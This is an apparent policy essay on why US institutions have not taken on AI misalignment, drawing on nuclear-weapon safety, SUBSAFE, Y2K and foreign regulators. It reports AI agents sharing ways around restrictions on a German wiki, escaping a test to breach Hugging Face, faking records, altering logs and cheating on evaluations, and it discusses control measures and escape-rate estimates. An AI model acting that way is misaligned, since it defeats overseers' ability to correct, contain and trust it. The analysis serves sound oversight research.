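In September, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal, the agents had used the site for weeks to communicate and to share ways around their restrictions. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. This was the same kind of misalignment that had led to the Hugging Face breach, but with no break-in to report, nobody outside the company heard of it until the researchers published.

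OpenAI explained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The company promised to write one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. That may be slightly too strong, since California's law covers some deception of developers and, according to Casar's letter, investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs during the July breach. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether such conduct met the law's threshold. The German website case is the best evidence in this episode for the legibility argument, because it went unreported even though similar conduct by the same company's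 agents brought in the FBI when it involved a break-in.

The same argument explains less of what happened after the disclosures. By September officials knew the models had been misaligned, because OpenAI had said so. The company still decided which weeks outside investigators could examine, when to restart training and when to release Astra. It also set its own emergency rule. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI can change it without asking anyone. Its August account mentions no government order behind any of these decisions. Officials could improvise when they wanted to stop a model, since the Commerce Department had earlier used export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

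Misalignment did move up the agenda, in that senators, a prime minister and the president all dealt publicly with its consequences. But by early December, none of the American offices in the table had publicly taken on a permanent duty to find out why a developer's model misbehaves. It may have been too soon to expect that, because less than five months had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure, including a congressional recess and an election. The FBI and the NSA may also have done work that isn't public. The damage was small compared with what officials fear from loss of control, so their response is a poor guide to what they would do after a disaster.

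The FTC's inquiry is the most likely source of lasting change without a new law. The commission has settled privacy cases with orders that bind a company for 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar settlement could require an AI developer to monitor its agents and let an outside assessor check the results, with penalties if it stopped.

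## Hazards without an enemy that governments have taken on

By early December 2026, no American office had publicly accepted a lasting duty to find out why AI models misbehave. The lack of an enemy does not seem enough to explain this, because governments have often taken on other dangers that involve no enemy. The US military took responsibility for preventing its own nuclear weapons from exploding by accident and its own submarines from sinking. In the late 1990s, the whole federal government prepared for a fault in how computers stored dates. Civilian nuclear power is an exception, because Congress protected nuclear secrets 28 years before the industry got a separate safety regulator.

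### Nuclear weapons that must not go off by accident

Early American atomic bombs were fairly safe in a crash, because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside, next to the conventional explosive that compresses it. A crash or fire could set off that explosive, probably starting at a single point. Designers call a weapon "one-point safe" if such a detonation produces practically no nuclear energy.

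The first sign that some weapons might fail this test came from data rather than an accident. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says that two designers reported in June 1959 that a weapon's safety seemed to depend on exactly where the detonation began. That cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military halted some production at once and restricted how crews handled the weapons.

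The United States had suspended nuclear tests, so the laboratory got President Eisenhower's approval for very small underground experiments. The team began with too little nuclear material for any reaction and added a little more each time until it detected one. It ran 35 of these experiments, starting in January 1960. They showed that one important weapon needed a safer design, which the laboratory had luckily already tested in full.

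In January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosive in some of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the redesign. They were assessing their own laboratory's work, and the chance may still have been small even without the redesign.

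Palomares was one of many accidents. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960 alone. It also describes a B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. One of the plane's two bombs came down by parachute with three of its four safety mechanisms damaged or activated. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion, and crews had sometimes flown with switches of that type in the wrong position. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the Air Force ended its round-the-clock airborne alert the next day.

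Officials had been calculating the risk in incompatible ways. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion given that an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident, which made the risk look smaller. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, resolved the disagreement by setting limits in a letter, which *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates to March 1968. The chance of a weapon exploding prematurely could be at most one in a billion over its lifetime in normal storage and handling, and at most one in a million per accident.

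The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, keeps both limits. Under its definition of one-point safety, if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The manual specifies who must certify each weapon, its equipment and its crews, and requires every unit that handles the weapons to be inspected at least every 24 months.

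Engineers still had to work out how to meet the limit. Sandia created a safety department, which found that parts meant to block stray electricity behaved unpredictably in fires. The staff filled a room with burned circuit boards to persuade managers and visiting officials of the danger. They then designed weapons with a barrier around the critical parts. A switch in the barrier opens only for a complex signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Another part is designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way. If two protections each fail in one of every thousand accidents, both will fail in one of every million, provided their failures are independent.

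Upgrading the stockpile was slow, even with a named owner, a numerical standard and several frightening accidents. Officers worried that extra switches might stop a weapon from working in war, and refitting old weapons was expensive. By 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new design, only half the stockpile had it.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of the *Thresher*

The nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never learned the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. On this account, spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine to the surface.

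The shipyard had received a warning during *Thresher*'s last maintenance period. Inspectors used a new ultrasonic test to check 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of this type, on the understanding that this would not delay the vessel. They found 14 per cent of the tested joints substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) within two months and issued the rules for certifying submarines that December. SUBSAFE covers only the structures and systems that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

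SUBSAFE certification depends on written evidence for each critical part, such as material records, test results and the signature of the person who did the work. Without these records, the Navy will not certify the part, however good the workmanship. Separate groups set the technical requirements, manage the submarines' cost and schedule, and audit the work, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement on their own.

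Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. In a report 61 years after the *Thresher* disaster, NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, said that no certified submarine had been lost at sea. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in those 61 years.

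SUBSAFE does not account for all of the drop in losses, since the earlier losses include small and primitive boats. *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety* (Callaghan, 1987) calls the sinking a catalyst that accelerated improvements, which suggests that some of them would have come anyway. Success also made staff careless. According to Sullivan, senior reviewers found by the mid-1980s that staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy set up an independent safety and audit office in September 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* four months later made the review more urgent.

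### The Year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read "00" as 1900. *Year 2000 Conversion*, an executive order President Clinton signed in February 1998, warned that such systems could produce errors or stop working. Nobody had attacked these systems. Programmers had caused the fault, mostly by trying to save scarce memory.

The government started late. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, and *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that only 21 per cent of the critical systems at the 24 main federal departments and agencies were ready in May 1997. Clinton then created a council under John Koskinen to oversee the agencies and work with states, companies and other countries. A House subcommittee graded each agency on public report cards, and the Energy Department found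 that these got senior managers' attention. Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years and provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. By December 1999, 99.9 per cent of the critical systems were ready.

Little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The worst federal failure was probably at a ground station for intelligence satellites, which did not return to full operation until 3 January. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, and concludes that the spending was justified.

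That judgement is open to question. The committee was surprised by how few problems occurred in countries that had prepared much less, although it thought some of them had caught up in the last two months. In late 1998 experts had predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of chips built into equipment would fail, but tests a year later pointed to 0.001 per cent. The committee was also defending an effort it had promoted. The case is good evidence that a government can mobilise against a hazard with no enemy, but weaker evidence that it can judge how much to spend.

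Most of the vulnerable systems belonged to private companies, so this case is the closest of the three to AI. The government left the repairs to the companies. Securities regulators reminded them that anti-fraud rules covered what they disclosed about their readiness, and took action against brokers who failed to report. Companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, because a firm that did nothing would mostly damage its own business. An AI developer has less reason to cooperate, since a misaligned agent may mostly harm others, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

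### Atomic energy got secrecy first

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a few months after the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The act created a category of secret called "restricted data" for information on nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. It covered even information that a private scientist had worked out alone. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. The act also set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that owned the country's nuclear material and developed its nuclear weapons.

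In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting the new industry and licensing its plants for safety. Critics complained for years that the first job weakened the second. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975.

The gap of 28 years somewhat exaggerates the neglect. There were no private power reactors to regulate in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission had advisers on reactor safety from the following year. But a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth did come late, and the order of events matches the prediction of the legibility argument. Spies had names and a foreign employer, so Congress set severe penalties for espionage at the start, but for two decades it left the Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear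 power and keeping it safe. The congressional proposals of December 2026 could repeat this arrangement, because they would place an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports.

### What the successful programmes had in common

| Case | Trigger | Standard | Office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Test data in 1959, then bomber crashes | At most a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion per accident | Sandia's safety department, within a Pentagon and laboratory programme | No accidental nuclear explosion, but slow upgrades |
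| Submarines | Loss of *Thresher*, 1963 | Written proof for every critical part | SUBSAFE, with an independent audit office from 1985 | No certified submarine lost |
| Year 2000 fault | A fixed date | Share of critical systems ready | President's Council, 1998 | Minor disruption |
| Civilian nuclear power | Complaints about a conflict of interest | Licensing rules for reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 | Separate safety regulator 28 years after the secrecy law |

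Governments can take on a hazard that has no adversary behind it, but these cases can't show how often they do, because the first three are well known for having gone well. A list of hazards that nobody took on would be longer and harder to compile.

Each time, something forced officials to act. For submarines it was a disaster, and for the Year 2000 fault it was a date nobody could postpone. The military's response to the 1959 test data is the most encouraging precedent for misalignment, because the military acted on calculations and laboratory work before any weapon had misfired. But the people who received that warning already built and controlled the weapons, and they could check the warning by experiment. Like the submarine disaster, the break-ins of 2026 were visible accidents, though they killed nobody. Misalignment has no deadline like the one for the Year 2000 fault.

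Authority over the system mattered at least as much. The Navy could order every submarine to stay shallow without asking a shipbuilder's permission, and the military could stop producing a bomb. No American official had similar standing authority over the test in which OpenAI's agents escaped. A military's responsibility for the safety of its own weapons does not extend to a commercial model in a private laboratory.

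A measurable standard is the hardest thing to copy for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that there is no agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable. They contrast this with the limit proposed by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed that of everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected bodies should set such limits, and accuse AI companies and safety groups of setting their own while citing an arms race and speculative existential risks.

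They are right that an industry should not choose its own limit. But Walske set the nuclear weapons standard less democratically than they recommend, in a letter to the weapons community. The standard proved useful largely because it gave engineers a number to design to.

Walske's limit for accidents assumed that the accident had already happened. An AI agency could likewise assume that a model is trying to escape and limit the chance that it succeeds. The agency could then limit the risk from a misaligned model without knowing how likely the model is to attempt something dangerous. If an escape would cost $10 billion, and the controls stop all but one attempt in 1,000, the expected loss is at most $10 million per attempt, even if the model is certain to try.

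Agencies could measure this with the exercises CNAS proposed, in which a red team plays the model. If the team failed in all of 1,000 realistic, independent attempts, the agencies could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three attempts in 1,000 would succeed. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million attempts, all of them failures. Sandia avoided the need for so many tests by relying on simple parts whose physical behaviour it understood, and by multiplying the failure rates of independent protections. Both methods are harder to apply to AI. A capable model might search for a switch that the engineers forgot, which a fire doesn't do. And if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, the two protections are not independent.

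SUBSAFE's standard is more modest, because its auditors check the evidence that people did the work. An AI auditor could ask for proof that a test had no internet connection, that the logs were complete and that somebody had tried the shutdown procedure. In OpenAI's case, such an audit might have caught the forbidden internet access in May. It would not have revealed the agents' goals, but the Navy began certifying submarines without knowing exactly why *Thresher* sank.

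The nuclear weapons programme is also a useful precedent for handling theft and misalignment together. The Department of Defense's manual covers accidents, unauthorised use and physical security, and requires officials to consider how a decision about one affects the others. At least two authorised people must normally be present when anyone works on a weapon, which guards against both sabotage and mistakes. The same officials in such a programme are accountable for both safety and security, although the two still compete for money.

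### What the Pentagon's rules on reliable AI cover

American defence policy already has terms that cover a misaligned model, and applying them requires neither an enemy nor a theory of the model's goals. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "reliable" and "governable". Later testing guidance explains "reliable" as dependably doing what the designers intended and not doing undesirable things. "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate a system if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

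The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, is more binding. It requires realistic testing and designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the military fields them. But the directive covers only weapon systems. It doesn't apply to an agent inside OpenAI, or to one that writes software for the Pentagon unless that agent is part of a weapon.

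For other systems, the principles need tests. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) propose checking whether a model will disable its oversight, copy itself elsewhere, deliberately underperform, sabotage a task or lie. They admit that no test can prove a model reliable, and compare theirs to a background check, which looks for reasons to reject an applicant. They would also test whether a model is governable by attacking the controls around it as a misaligned model might. Agencies would set acceptable results in advance, start the model on unclassified, low-stakes work, and gradually give it more access.

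The memo also identifies some leverage over developers. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed flexible prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon could refuse to move from a prototype to full production until the model passed these tests. This leverage is real, but it is limited to what a customer can demand. A developer could change only the version it sells to the military, or decide that the contract isn't worth the effort. The Pentagon may also have other priorities, since its January 2026 strategy ranked speed above alignment.

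Pistillo and Stix raise another problem with the word "intended". A model can follow its developer's rules and still fail to do what the government wants, for instance by refusing intelligence work that conflicts with a privacy rule. A defence tester might record the model as unreliable while the developer would consider it aligned, so the standard would have to specify whose intentions count.

### Britain, the European Union and China on loss of control

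Other governments have approached loss of control through different institutions, and some have gone further than Washington. Who works on the problem, and what they can require developers to do, show how far a government has gone more reliably than its statements do.

Britain has the strongest technical team. The AI Security Institute puts its budget at about £66 million a year, several times that of CAISI, and has more than 100 technical staff. Its work since ministers renamed it in February 2025 has included harms without a human perpetrator, which critics of the change feared it would ignore. The institute has tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers and whether they deliberately underperform, and it has a team working on how to control models that may be misaligned.

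In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund with an initial £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had supported about 60 projects in eight countries. Some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, the institute is funding work on misalignment, which makes it hard to argue that the "security" label itself excludes the subject.

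The institute's weakness is that ministers set it up inside the science department without statutory powers, so it tests models by agreement with their developers. In July 2026 it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop a test in California, although it could stop one on its own machines.

The European Union has more legal power. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law.

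The code treats theft and misalignment together in one reporting rule. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code's examples include the exfiltration of a model's weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, and the official who receives the report doesn't need to know which was responsible.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had about 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them deal with the safety of advanced models. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use these powers against a large American developer.

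Europe has a legal category for misalignment that doesn't require an enemy, because the Commission regulates AI largely as a product. Under product safety law, a manufacturer has duties whether or not anyone meant the product to cause harm. This approach is limited because the law is strongest once a company offers a model in Europe, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still inside a developer's test. But it suggests that the best office to handle misalignment may not be a security institution.

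In China, official language is further ahead of any visible programme. A national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. Both versions discuss the possibility of AI escaping human control, and the second puts more emphasis on preventing it. But the framework is guidance and creates no office to investigate a misaligned model.

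In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay arguing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Officials can learn from an essay in *Qiushi* which concerns the leadership considers respectable, but it gives them no staff or budget.

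China's regulators have authority over private developers. A company must register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, and officials can delay the launch. The required tests mainly check a model's output for problems such as politically forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still deceive its developer about a task. Researchers at state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested models for deception and self-replication, but their results don't appear to determine whether a company may release a model.

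That could change. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards include tests for loss of control, regulators could add them to a registration process that companies must already complete.

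## Whether legibility alone explains the imbalance

Britain and the European Union have put both loss of control and espionage on their agendas, so one danger does not have to exclude the other. The two may still compete in Washington, however. Espionage crowds out misalignment only if officials' attention is scarce and espionage takes up attention that misalignment would otherwise receive.

### Does espionage crowd out misalignment?

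Political scientists have good evidence that attention is scarce. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that governments rarely lack information. Agencies, researchers and interest groups supply more than anyone can use, so the difficulty is choosing what to act on. Specialised offices can work on hundreds of issues at once, but a president or the full Congress can deal with only a few at a time. Most policies therefore change slowly for years and then suddenly when a problem reaches the top. The people who run a policy day to day also tend to ignore information that doesn't fit their view of it. For example, the people who made American farm policy once ignored the environmental effects of pesticides because they were concerned with raising output.

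Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, tested whether some subjects push others aside. They took the annual speeches in which the governments of the United States and five European countries set out their priorities, sorted the contents by topic and calculated how widely each year's speeches spread their attention. Leaving out the controls for country, party and length, their model was:

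diversity this year = constant + a × diversity last year + b × share of attention given to one topic

A negative b means that attention narrows when the topic takes a larger share of it. The estimate was −1.04 for foreign affairs and −0.51 for defence. For science, technology and communications it was +3.95, the highest of any topic, so governments tend to mention technology when they have room for many subjects.

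Some of this is arithmetic, because spending more time on a common topic narrows a speech and adding a rare one broadens it. Jennings and colleagues argue that the effect goes further. Their data cover speeches, not budgets, and end in 2008. But they also found that core subjects such as defence and foreign affairs do not displace one another. An alarm about China could therefore push misalignment aside if officials class misalignment as technology policy, but probably not if they class it as defence. Legibility would then help determine whether crowding out happens at all.

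More direct evidence would be staff or money moved from one problem to the other, or clauses dropped. CAISI is the obvious place to look. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. The think tank IFP considers that too little for the duties the administration has given it. In June 2026 members of the House Science Committee tried to authorise more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. There is no sign that anyone diverted the extra money to counterintelligence.

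In April the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). These problems weaken an office that could study misalignment, but they are not evidence that work on espionage replaced work on misalignment.

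The best sign of crowding out would be how CAISI's staff divide their time, but outsiders can't see that. The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include assessing adversaries' systems, foreign influence and hidden back doors, but does not mention misalignment. The centre evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 this year, which leaves a small team less time for other work. However, the same page features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is a form of misalignment.

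Congressional attention to both Chinese copying and misalignment grew after OpenAI's agents put misalignment in the news in July 2026. Members of Congress announced another distillation bill in October, and two committee chairmen reported on Chinese models in November, while other members were preparing new bills on developers' own systems. This counts against the simple claim that the two subjects compete for one fixed slot on the agenda, because interest in Chinese copying should then have fallen. Jennings and colleagues would expect attention to both to grow if Congress had begun to treat both as security matters. Crowding out may still happen inside a small office such as CAISI, but there is little evidence for it.

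### Protection against theft can also contain a model

Some security measures work against both espionage and misalignment. Brundage imagines a data centre whose cables carry only approved kinds of queries and answers, and where several people must approve any transfer of weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes of unexplained data can leave each day, a spy or the model itself would need 200 days to copy them out. This matters for loss of control because, as CNAS explains, operators lose most of their power to change a model or shut it down once it is running on somebody else's machines.

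Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) write in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that if the government required companies to protect their model weights only to keep them from China, the same protection would make it harder for terrorists to get them. They compare this to the United States' decision to end its biological weapons programme, which was meant to keep such weapons from its adversaries but also reduced the danger to everyone else.

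Security budgets can pay for useful tests too, since the skills CAISI's staff use to look for back doors in Chinese models also help them find accidental faults in American ones.

The overlap has limits. OpenAI's agents did not need to take any weights to attack Hugging Face, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped them. CNAS also warns about models that help build their successors. Such a model could write biased training data or overlook faults in the next model without leaving the developer's network.

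Heavy security can also hinder alignment research. Brundage points out that dividing up information leaves fewer people to look at each research problem. Outside evaluators need access to a model, and each person given access is one more whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe. A developer that wants both security and outside scrutiny has to pay for vetted evaluators and secure places for them to work.

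### Developers gain from one policy and pay for the other

An American developer benefits when the government punishes a foreign company for copying its model, and taxpayers bear most of the cost. Limiting what a developer may do with its own model, by contrast, exposes the developer to delays, audits and fines. Companies therefore have good reason to lobby for action on theft and to be wary of rules on misalignment. The progress of H.R. 8283, which followed complaints from developers, fits this explanation.

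But developers don't want every kind of protection against theft. Brundage explains that security measures slow down research and annoy researchers, who may leave for a competitor. No company could accept a measure that halved its speed when its rivals were only a few months behind. In early 2025, he wrote that some developers did not even aim to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

This makes compulsory protection of weights a useful test. The threat of theft is highly legible, and RAND has already written standards that an auditor could check. If legibility alone were decisive, Congress would probably have imposed such standards. Instead, Congress told the NSA to write guidance, and federal agencies still cannot make an ordinary commercial developer follow it. Commercial interest explains this better than legibility does, although a general reluctance to regulate American companies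 would have the same effect.

The government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is more ambiguous. After officials used export law to take the models offline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, according to Transformer. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little influence on the outcome. Business interests may have mattered more than the tests, though some officials may have wanted the models back for the government's own use. But officials had also been willing to impose a large cost on an American company by shutting the models down.

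Developers have some commercial reason to work on alignment, since customers will not trust an agent with important work if it lies about the results. CNAS still expects competition to make developers underinvest in alignment, and says outsiders can hardly judge whether a developer is doing enough.

### Theft has better-known remedies

Officials may also prefer problems they know how to solve. Security engineers know what to try against model theft, even though nobody can guarantee that a determined state won't succeed. Brundage's examples of valuable secrets that are kept safe include the private keys that underpin secure communication on the internet. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people use the systems that depend on them. Most users of a model likewise never need to handle the file containing its weights.

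Even here, some of the tools are unfinished. Confidential computing, one promising method, uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. When Brundage wrote, it did not yet work at the scale of the largest models, and nobody had tested it enough to rely on it against serious attackers. He recommended government support for research, because a company that pays for a better defence cannot capture all the benefit it creates for others.

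Alignment is in a worse state, and an obvious remedy can backfire. A model that developers punish for cheating on programming tasks may learn to hide it. CNAS describes a less intuitive approach, in which developers tell the model during training that such shortcuts are acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but they were less likely to deceive or sabotage in other settings. Developers could then address the shortcuts through the instructions they give the model in use. A legislator who banned cheating in training might rule out this better method.

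Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to exploiting flaws in their tasks, even though both were more capable than earlier models. Some of their successors were even more capable but misbehaved less. Developers can therefore improve a model's behaviour, but they can't promise that the next model will behave better.

Tractability is a good explanation for why no law requires a developer to prove that its model is aligned, since nobody could write a reliable test. It is a weaker explanation for CAISI's small budget. If alignment is unsolved, governments have a reason to pay for research, and Brundage's argument for public money applies at least as well to alignment as to security. Tractability also doesn't explain the lack of federal rules on containment. Engineers know how to cut a test off from the internet and keep complete logs,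 but no federal law requires developers to do either when they test their own commercial models.

### A risk the Pentagon chose to accept

Some officials know about misalignment and put something else first. The clearest case is the strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", and much of the document turns this ranking into procedure:

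- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion when it buys them.
- Officials must measure how fast the strategy's main projects deploy AI and report the figures monthly.
- A Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- Officials should weigh risks as they would in wartime.

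Hegseth's reason is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and the side that learns faster will win. CNAS accepts the urgency but argues that commanders will get little use out of systems they can't trust. Khlaaf and Myers West reject more of his argument, since they consider the military benefits unproven, and they warn that hurried adoption could give adversaries insecure systems to attack. The dispute depends partly on facts that are hard to establish from public sources, such as how quickly China is fielding comparable systems and how often the models fail in military use.

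The strategy is strong evidence against the claim that legibility alone explains the imbalance. Someone who favours the legibility argument could reply that the ranking was easy to make because the department will have monthly figures for speed, while the strategy requires none for alignment and does not define the term. As CNAS notes, a lexicon from the department's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values, which would be hard to report monthly.

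A better measure might not change the ranking, however. An official who believes that losing the race would be a catastrophe could accept a misalignment risk of 1 per cent as readily as an unknown one. A statute has more force with officials who would prefer to move faster, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the model assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533. The strategy also covers only one department, and the FBI or the Commerce Department might weigh the risks differently.

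### "Safety" became a partisan word

Party politics is another possible explanation. In early 2025 a former senior Commerce Department employee described the new administration as "allergic" to the word "safety" when applied to AI, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned at the time about losing talented technical staff. Officials who associate a word with the other party may reject proposals that use it, regardless of their content.

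The Pentagon strategy similarly associates responsible AI with politics. Its passage on "Responsible AI" promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with realism and begins by rejecting diversity programmes and "social ideology". A reader could easily conclude that responsible AI is about political opinions and has little to do with whether a model follows instructions.

But much of the work continued after the vocabulary changed. When the Commerce Secretary took "safety" out of CAISI's name in June 2025, Carson welcomed the news that the institute's "core mission" would continue and credited support from both parties, in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group wanted the institute to survive and had reason to sound positive, but Transformer's sources confirmed a year later that the centre was still testing the most advanced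 models.

By late 2026 Congress was less divided over safety than the administration's language suggested. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October letter in which the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds urged the administration to set new safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for "sandbox evasion" (getting out of a closed test environment). Most of the bills on developers' own models also had sponsors from both parties. Partisanship is therefore a reasonable explanation for CAISI's change of name and perhaps for the loss of Burns, but a poor one for Congress's failure to pass a law.

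### Why advocates talk about China

Advocates may also emphasise China because doing so persuades people who would ignore other arguments. A June 2026 letter about CAISI from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, cited the centre's research on security vulnerabilities and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone who wants to protect CAISI has an incentive to talk about that work, even if they care more about misalignment.

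Securitisation theory describes how this kind of persuasion works. The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority persuades an audience to treat it as one. The speaker (the securitising actor) claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable (the referent object). If the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The theory is about whether people accept the claim, so a successful claim may be false.

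Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They distinguished texts about threats, which name an adversary and call for exceptional measures, from texts about risks, which call for precautions and regulation. They also labelled passages in each text by theme. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Militarisation accounted for 10.7 per cent of the report's labels and regulation for 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, militarisation accounted for 1.6 per cent and regulation for 20.3 per cent.

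The study shows that official bodies describe AI differently, roughly in line with their mandates. Its sample is small, and the researchers chose the texts themselves. This explanation also depends on the texts having changed people's minds, which the researchers did not measure.

They class Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) as a text about a national threat. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI systems could match human researchers by about 2027 and then rapidly improve themselves, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought the leading laboratories protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China, and that the American government would eventually take charge of the work.

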